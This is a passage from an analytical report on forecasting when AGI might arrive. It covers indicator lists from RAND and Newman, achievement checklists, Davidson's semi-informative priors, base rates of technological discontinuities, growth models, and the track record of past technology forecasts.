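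The memory candidate has held up better, since people still commonly complained in 2025 that AI didn't learn from experience, but it also needs a test. Cremer and Whittlestone recognize that their graph has no times on it, so if one milestone quickly leads to the rest, the warning could come too late to help. They also worry that researchers could use a good map of what AI lacks to decide what to work on next. They prefer to tolerate some false alarms because they consider a missed warning worse than wasted monitoring.

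### RAND's ratings and indicators

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that often come up in discussions of strategy. Scaling laws (fourth row) are regular relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Better AI needs it, but it isn't enough alone |
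| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods or tests could break them |
| Forecasts of a particular year | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

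These ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is. Sarma and colleagues say that the ratings do not measure how well a signal predicts a date. A signal can be highly robust and still have a likelihood ratio near 1, as investment may.

The high rating for forecasts moving earlier seems too generous. Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to err in the same direction. When several groups move their forecasts earlier together, it is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

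The second list covers five areas to monitor. Four are included because each bears on a question that divides forecasters, and the fifth because of its importance to national security.

| Area | Question it bears on | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? | Expert level on some tests, well below it on the most novel |
| Automation of AI research | Could AI development speed itself up? | Large reported productivity gains, with people directing the research |
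| Economic utility | How long after a capability appears does the economy change? | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in aggregate statistics |
| Investment in computing power | Do returns diminish at very large scale? | Leading training runs costing $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sensitive capabilities | Can AI carry out complex operations in areas such as hacking and biology? | Broad knowledge, limited ability to act alone |

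Starting from disagreements is a good way to build a list because it favors observations that would change somebody's mind, but most of the indicators here have no numbers attached. The status column also goes out of date quickly. It lists AI as well below experts on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, but Sarma and colleagues report elsewhere that a Google model had scored about 85% on the test by February 2026.

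### Newman's two scenarios

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, January 2025) came closest to choosing signals by how well they separate one future from another. It describes the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that Newman found credible, then lists the differences between them that an outsider could observe. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

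In the slow scenario, AI keeps getting better at self-contained problems with clear answers, and benchmark results keep impressing people. Agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) mostly disappoint. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but society has not changed drastically.

The main brake in this scenario is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

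1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI does its half 1,000 times faster, the whole job goes just under twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. So once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters more than further speed.

In the fast scenario, AI-generated training data and AI-assisted research sustain progress, and further breakthroughs let AI learn continuously and handle messy work. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. There had arguably been one major breakthrough, training models to reason step by step, in the roughly 22 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its o3 model. AGI seemed to need several more, and so at least twice as long.

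Newman expected that, if the fast scenario were true, there would be major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The table gives their scores as of December 2026.

| Indicator | What would count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Superhuman scores on very hard tests, and gains on tasks without clear right answers | Partly met |
| Work outside the chat window | More ability at jobs that require finding scattered information | Met |
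| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Too vague |
| Agents | Widespread use, with coherent plans lasting several hours | Partly met |
| Long tasks | People using AI for longer and longer jobs and finding it worth the cost | Met |
| Adoption | Use beyond early adopters, with AI fitting in as a new employee would | Partly met |
| Larger models | An unusually large model that is better at many things at once | Partly met |
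| Data center spending | Continued geometric growth | Met |
| Breakthroughs | At least one a year as important as reasoning models | Too vague |

**Reasoning.** Newman defined "superhuman" as beating the score that leading specialists would get if each answered the questions in their own subject. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests Newman named, but that figure alone doesn't show how specialists would do. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence, since specialists had years to find it. Gains on open-ended work are harder to establish. Most of the successes Thompson lists outside mathematics and code still had results that could be clearly checked, such as whether a designed protein stuck to its target. In one exception, human experts judged AI reports on mouse brain data and preferred those by teams of agents to those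 by a single agent 75% of the time, but this doesn't show how AI compares with human specialists.

Thompson reports a project that satisfies two indicators, work outside the chat window and long tasks. A five-person investment research team with almost no background in biology gave an Anthropic model a 35-page prompt and asked for new scorpion antivenom proteins. The model directed more than 300 helper agents, read the literature, ran design software and emailed a scientist at a manufacturer, whose answer it used a few hours later. The work took 64 hours and $49,997 of computing. Of the 211 designs made, 17 bound to their targets. In another case, an engineer at Anthropic coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system.

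**Agents and adoption.** Those cases leave little doubt that agents can work coherently for hours. Whether their use is "widespread" depends on a threshold that Newman did not give. Some of the most striking growth was at Anthropic, an AI company, where early adopters work. Thompson reports that the number of code changes merged there each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. ChatGPT had already spread well beyond early adopters when it reached 100 million users in two months, but using a chatbot is very different from treating AI as a new colleague. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found gains for some workers but none in aggregate statistics.

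**Larger models and spending.** Claude Fable 5.2 combined advances in physics, electronics and software, which fits the second half of the indicator on larger models. The first half is hard for outsiders to check because leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. The spending indicator is met, since Sarma and colleagues found investment still growing in early 2026. But any steady percentage increase is geometric, however small, so Newman needed to specify a rate.

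**Robustness.** This indicator has no test or baseline, and there are anecdotes to support either answer. In November, Thompson logged 48 AI agents' discovery of an unrecorded Maya site, then withdrew the entry because the agents had overlooked a 2025 paper that mapped the site. When an AI agent performed brain surgery on a mouse in October, a vet approved every irreversible step and held a physical kill switch. These precautions were prudent, but they leave us with little evidence of how the agent would have done alone.

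**Breakthroughs.** Researchers at MIT showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could improve another neural network by editing its parameters directly, without training. By changing 0.016% of a small model's parameters, it raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Thompson quotes a researcher who reproduced the results and called this a step change, though only in small networks. People could disagree for years about whether it is as significant as the arrival of reasoning models. Newman also allowed gradual progress that crosses an important threshold to count as a breakthrough, so almost any sudden improvement might qualify.

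Three indicators are met, four are partly met, two cannot be scored, and none has clearly failed. These results look more like the fast scenario than the slow one, especially for agents, which in the slow scenario keep disappointing people until well after 2030.

However, the count overstates the strength of the case. The indicators overlap, because a model that reasons better also tends to be a better agent and to manage longer tasks. Impressive mathematics was part of both scenarios, so it does little to distinguish them. The evidence is thinnest for the indicators that would distinguish them best, which are open-ended work, robustness and deep adoption. Much of that evidence also comes from Thompson's log, which collects successes, often from the companies' own announcements, so it is good evidence that AI can do something once but not of how often it fails.

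Newman's article said that how much AI is accelerating AI research is probably the most important question, but left it off the list because outsiders might not be able to see the answer. Outsiders can now see part of it, because in November 2026 the evaluator METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI itself. One reader had objected in 2025 that a tenfold boost to AI researchers' productivity would barely register on Newman's list. The criticism was fair, and an updated list should include how much AI is accelerating AI research.

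### Checklists of achievements

Some lists are meant to record how far AI has come. Thompson's list has 50 items for artificial superintelligence, which he defines as expert-level performance in practically any field, a lower bar than exceeding the best experts. The items range from a first major mathematical proof to a billion humanoid robots in homes, the end of crime and faster-than-light travel.

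Most of the items on the list are lagging indicators. By a rough count, only ten describe something that could happen in a laboratory before AI reached expert level in every field, such as AI improving its own code or making a new discovery. The rest require mass production, new laws or a reorganized society. For example, jobs becoming optional for practically everyone would follow superintelligence, probably by many years. Item 33, a million fully autonomous humanoid robots in workplaces, might also take a long time. Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in October 2026, and Thompson estimates hundreds to a few thousand units by the end of the year.

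Thompson seems to have had no fixed standard for completing one of the early items, item 6, "First new discovery". Of 22 consecutive log entries from October and November 2026, 13 were filed under it, including the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two possible new planets, yet he was still marking the item as partly achieved.

The percentage of a checklist that AI has completed is an unreliable guide to how long the rest will take, because the easy items tend to get done first. Suppose AI completed 20 of 50 items in two years. At that pace, the other 30 would take three more years, but they could take longer if they are harder. If the list includes faster-than-light travel, which may be physically impossible, it may never reach 100%, however capable AI becomes. The remaining items could also take less than three years if AI speeds up its own development.

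The percentage of items completed also depends on how finely the list's author divides them. If AI has completed ten items on a list of 50, including "a new discovery", completion stands at 20%. If the author splits that item into ten sciences, and AI has made discoveries in all of them, completion rises to 32% (19 of 59) although AI has achieved nothing new. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A percentage can show that more items are complete than last year, but estimating a date also requires evidence about how long the remaining items will take.

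A lagging list is still useful for checking claims that the transformation has already happened. If someone asserts that AI has made most work unnecessary, the fact that jobs are not yet optional is strong evidence against it. It is not evidence against the narrower claim that a superintelligent system exists inside some company, because the social effects would not have had time to appear. Lagging items can also confirm an earlier signal, as they do for recessions. If agents are as capable as companies announce, their effects should eventually appear in lagging items, which an announcement alone cannot bring about.

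### Triggers without tripwires

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI finishing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. They also caution against treating indicators as tripwires, thresholds that, once crossed, start a response decided in advance. These positions are compatible because crossing a trigger would oblige officials to review their assumptions, and what they did next would depend on the circumstances.

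Sarma and colleagues use recent history to argue against tripwires. AI passed professional exams and beat tests designed to stay difficult for years, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on context nobody can fully foresee.

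But the same history could support tripwires. If governments had made no commitment to act when AI passed a bar exam, their inaction shows only that milestones alone prompt little action. Grace suggests that a person who says beforehand "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside" finds it easier to leave when it does. Sarma and colleagues also draw on the logic of AI developers' own safety frameworks, which are effectively tripwires because they require stronger protections once a model has certain dangerous abilities. An automatic response makes most sense where delay would be very harmful and the threshold is easy to test, as with some abilities in hacking or biology. It is less necessary for jobs and wages if governments have already built the programs they would need.

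By late 2026, AI had come close enough to both of RAND's example triggers that people could dispute whether it had met them. Agents built the prototype operating system in eight days, which might have taken a human team many weeks, but one engineer coordinated them throughout. Claude was writing over 90% of the changes merged into Anthropic's core code, with human guidance, but writing code is only part of research. Officials who had adopted the triggers as worded would have to decide whether AI had met them. Since the triggers call only for a review, holding one now would be sensible, because an unnecessary review would waste little time or money.

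## Base rates from the history of technology

How much a signal should change a forecast depends on the forecast's starting probability. History can provide a starting probability for AGI without evidence about what current AI systems can do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether it has produced AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving soon. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

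### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed a similar puzzle about the sun. Someone knows only that it has risen every day so far, and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance from 0 to 1 to be equally likely at the outset. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the probability of success on the next trial is then

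(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The observer behaves as if they had already seen two extra trials, one success and one failure.

If each year of AI research is a trial, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures. The probability of AGI in the next year is then 1/72, or about 1.4%. The probability of failure in all of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. That leaves about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

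Applied from 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. These starting estimates are too high because the rule doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year. Seventy years of failure have lowered the estimate considerably, but it is probably still too high because it started so high.

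### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the initial 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. If that is 1/*N*, and *n* trials have failed, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice for 1/*N* is 1/300, which gives 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or about 2.6%, for the next ten years. This is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives for the same history.

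A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies even odds of success within the first 299 years, so 70 years of failure are unsurprising and lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. Anyone whose near-term estimate is very low must have another reason, such as believing from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

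The formula also assumes a particular rate at which failures lower the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, 50 failures reduce the annual chance to 1/150 under Davidson's usual setting and to 1/600 under a more extreme one. He rejects the extreme setting because 50 failures should not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year.

The first-trial probability matters much more, and Davidson draws on four reference classes to choose it. The third column below shows the formula's result after 70 years of failure.

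| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% | Weakly informative |
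| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | Least informative |

For the top row, Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out projects that failed, his cautious estimate is lower than those cases alone would suggest. The second row checks the whole method. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each gets a generous first-trial probability, the method will predict frequent transformations that nobody expects. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the same point with mind reading and indefinite life extension, which seem to belong to the same class as AGI.

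The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which corresponds to a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. He sets the probability per trial so that the two methods would give the same answer if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole.

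AI research has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed papers, Davidson's preferred measure, rose by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, each calendar year counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula then gives a probability of 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, by 2036. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 4%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the future trials have more effect because the 300 in the denominator stays the same.

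A third version counts each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Its central estimate is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million to $100 million on a cautious assumption, or $100 billion on an aggressive one. The estimate is higher partly because of a separate choice about when to start counting. If AGI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain, failures from before developers could afford that much are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Davidson gives this view half the weight.

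Sarma and colleagues estimate that leading training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion by early 2026, a decade earlier than the cautious spending assumption projected. More of the trials have therefore already taken place, but none produced AGI, so the faster spending does not simply raise the estimate for the remaining years.

In his overall estimate, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give a chance of 1% to 18% by 2036.

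Davidson's model simplifies AI research by treating it as a series of random trials. He can choose the probability of success on the first trial to match a judgment about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and the length of a trial then hardly matters. This addresses an objection from a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, who called the approach useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years but were within a factor of two of the simple model after a few decades.

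A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out all evidence of how close AI is to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. It could now make them too low. The estimate is best treated as a starting point to adjust using that evidence.

### How often technological progress jumps

Even a good estimate of when AGI will arrive leaves open whether gradual signals would come first. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looks for a base rate of sudden advances. The researchers collected inventions that might have been abrupt advances, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. They then found historical data on related measures, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day.

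The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the record has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

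Of 38 trends, 15 had at least one large jump and 12, or 32%, had one that was both large and robust. Ten events were responsible for the latter:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
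- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

AI Impacts describes the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary trend will jump, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure also depends on how much of each trend's history the researchers examined, which ranged from a few years to thousands of years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average rate of large jumps of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade. At that rate, someone following 50 measures of AI should expect about one large jump every 20 years, so a single one doesn't justify a strong conclusion.

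The study included two measures of AI, and neither jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend. Computer chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was also a few years ahead, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

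Someone watching a different trend could have predicted some of the jumps. In 1919 an airplane crossed the Atlantic about four times faster than the fastest liners. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. Missiles are an even clearer case, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than airplanes could have forecast the 1957 jump.

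AI could follow the same pattern if a system is worth using only once it can reliably finish a whole job. Its reliability might improve for years while its use for that job stayed near zero. Reliability would then be the useful leading indicator, and a count of completed jobs would give almost no warning. Karnofsky imagines a similar case in which AI matches the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, then people. Progress would be steady, but AI might show little ability to do science until very near the end.

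Nuclear weapons were harder to predict from past trends. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful. The warning came from physics, and only a few people were in a position to understand it. With superconductors, there was about a year of warning. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin until 1986, when researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at about that temperature. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year.

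Jumps may also be signals. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

A technology can jump on one measure without a similar jump in its effects. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Trends in single product features, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. If AI follows this pattern, a sudden rise on one benchmark should be more common than a sudden rise in how useful AI is overall.

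The study is therefore moderate evidence that some measurable trend will move before a major shift, but much weaker evidence that people will have chosen the right trend to watch.

### Economic growth as a reference class

Transformative AI would change the whole economy, so another approach is to ask how often economic growth has sped up. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into periods of steady growth, or modes. In the version he prefers, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. Industry is gradually bringing the doubling time down to 6.3 years. Hanson also includes an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, with a doubling time of 34 million years.

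Each growth mode was about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next transition is similar, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The date of such a transition is much less certain. If the industrial mode ended after as much total growth as the hunting or farming modes, the next one should have started in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also put the present mode's doubling time at about 15 years and expected it to shorten, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. In a later version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

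David Roodman, in work for Open Philanthropy, replaces the separate modes with a single accelerating process. Without its random shocks, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. An infinite number of doublings would take only about 63 years, so the equation sends output to infinity on a definite date. With random shocks included, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

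Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman reads his model's prediction of it as a sign that growth is unstable and could surge or collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model predicted a collapse instead. The model also predicts the most relevant periods of history poorly. When it was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was larger than the earlier trend implied. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

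An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot) fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population data and projected an infinite population in 2026, giving the exact day, Friday, November 13, as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, and the world had about eight billion people in 2023. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that this kind of curve fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Population grew more slowly before that period and has fallen below the curve since.

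In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the older data cannot support such models. One influential set of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel finds that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration, and if the change was a one-off, there is less reason to expect another like it.

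In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but notes that Hanson's episodes also point to an enormous acceleration. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that people who don't know why growth sped up should use the base rate, and give a significant probability to another acceleration each time the economy doubles. This is a reasonable argument for not ruling out another acceleration, but the base rate comes from two or three transitions, so a single disputed case changes it a great deal.

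Other evidence, however, supports a reference class in which growth slows. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages across countries and periods. An index that gains two points a year grows by 2% when it stands at 100 but by only 1% at 200. A forecaster who started from this pattern would expect the growth rate to fall unless something changed the pattern.

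### Choosing and weighting reference classes

The choice of reference class can determine a forecast before anyone considers evidence about AI. AGI is an ambitious research goal, a hard problem in computer science, a way to automate work and a possible cause of faster growth, and each description suggests different past cases. Even within the class that Davidson considers most informative, his ten-year probabilities range from 0.3% to 7.8%.

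The starting date causes the same problem. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count then lowers Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. Weighting each year by how much technology advanced in it brings the estimate back up to 3.1%. This kind of weighting can sometimes correct for a strange choice of reference class, but it is also a judgment.

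Forecasters can reduce the problem by weighting several reference classes and updating the weights based on the record. Suppose someone in 1956 had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/300. The chance of 70 straight failures is 41% under the higher figure and 81% under the lower one, so after those failures the higher figure's weight falls from 50% to about 34%. The combined probability for the next ten years is then 0.34 × 7.8% + 0.66 × 2.6%, or about 4.4%.

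Weighting makes the disagreement visible but doesn't remove it, because the initial weights are still judgments. Averaging also favors the higher estimates. Giving half the weight to a class that implies a probability near zero at most halves the result, while adding a class that implies a high probability can multiply it many times over. For example, a 10% weight on a model that gives a 50% chance adds five percentage points, which is more than the entire estimate above.

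Bayes' rule then combines the starting probability with a signal. A 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years corresponds to odds of 0.027, and a signal with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 0.22, or a probability of about 18%. Starting from Laplace's 12%, the same signal gives about 53%. Reaching even odds requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 37 from the first starting point and about 7 from the second.

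If a forecaster has already used growth in computing power to count trials, also using it as a signal would count the same evidence twice, as with overlapping signals.

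## How accurate past technology forecasts were

Deciding how much a signal should change a forecast takes judgment, and past predictions can show how good such judgments tend to be. Several researchers have checked published technology forecasts and counted how many came true. Success rates for sizable sets of predictions range from 3% to about 50%, partly because the researchers scored them differently.

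### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning that the innovation had not arrived but still might. About 45% of the predictions were judged accurate, with an average rating of 2 or lower, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) review for Open Philanthropy, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

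The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated included months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thinks falling costs explain this, because they made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it. The economist John Kay has a similar view of the list. He points out that someone who projected the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more progress in transport, materials and medicine than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

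This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, which also depend on computing. But the successful predictions mostly required an existing trend to continue, whereas a forecast of transformative AI also requires judging what the trend will lead to.

Kahn and Wiener did much worse on confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably put the main list above 83%. Giving all 100 predictions a 90% chance would result in a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser's reading is somewhat uncertain, because Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular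 aspect of the future.

### Accuracy by method and time span

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared many forecasts on nine attributes, including method, subject and time span. Only method and time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as fitting a curve to past data and extending it, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

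Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, but this could also be because the experts chose safer events to predict.

That work began with 310 verified forecasts. Carie Mullins, who co-authored it, led a larger follow-up for the US Defense Department in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numeric trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess. The team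 could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and time span still leave most of its accuracy unexplained.

Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to farming. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the predicted time span. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that the researchers could verify, 152 (35%) succeeded.

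| Method | Forecasts verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its support for trends over experts is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document. Results also varied widely within a method. Among the documents that used quantitative trends, the forecasts in one from NASA succeeded 68% of the time, and those in one from the UN's food agency succeeded 20% of the time. The differences in the table therefore reflect a few documents and their subjects as much as the methods.

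Unlike the earlier studies, this one found no effect of time span. Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead 36%. But the scoring rule allowed an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a thirty-year one, so a government that has to prepare by a certain date would not consider two such forecasts equally accurate.

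Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. However, this finding covers only events that have happened, because researchers can't otherwise calculate an error in years. Forecasts of things that never arrived, such as commonplace flying cars, count as failures but don't enter the average. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading of old predictions, gives the impression that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible but often expected it too soon.

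### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

In 2022, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about technology but were famous for their stories, which reduced the risk of picking people famous for having been right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports that Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's success rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the last column counts as wrong.

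| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's success rate | Stricter success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction went beyond what people expected at the time. Leaving out ambiguous cases again, Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and photographs. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

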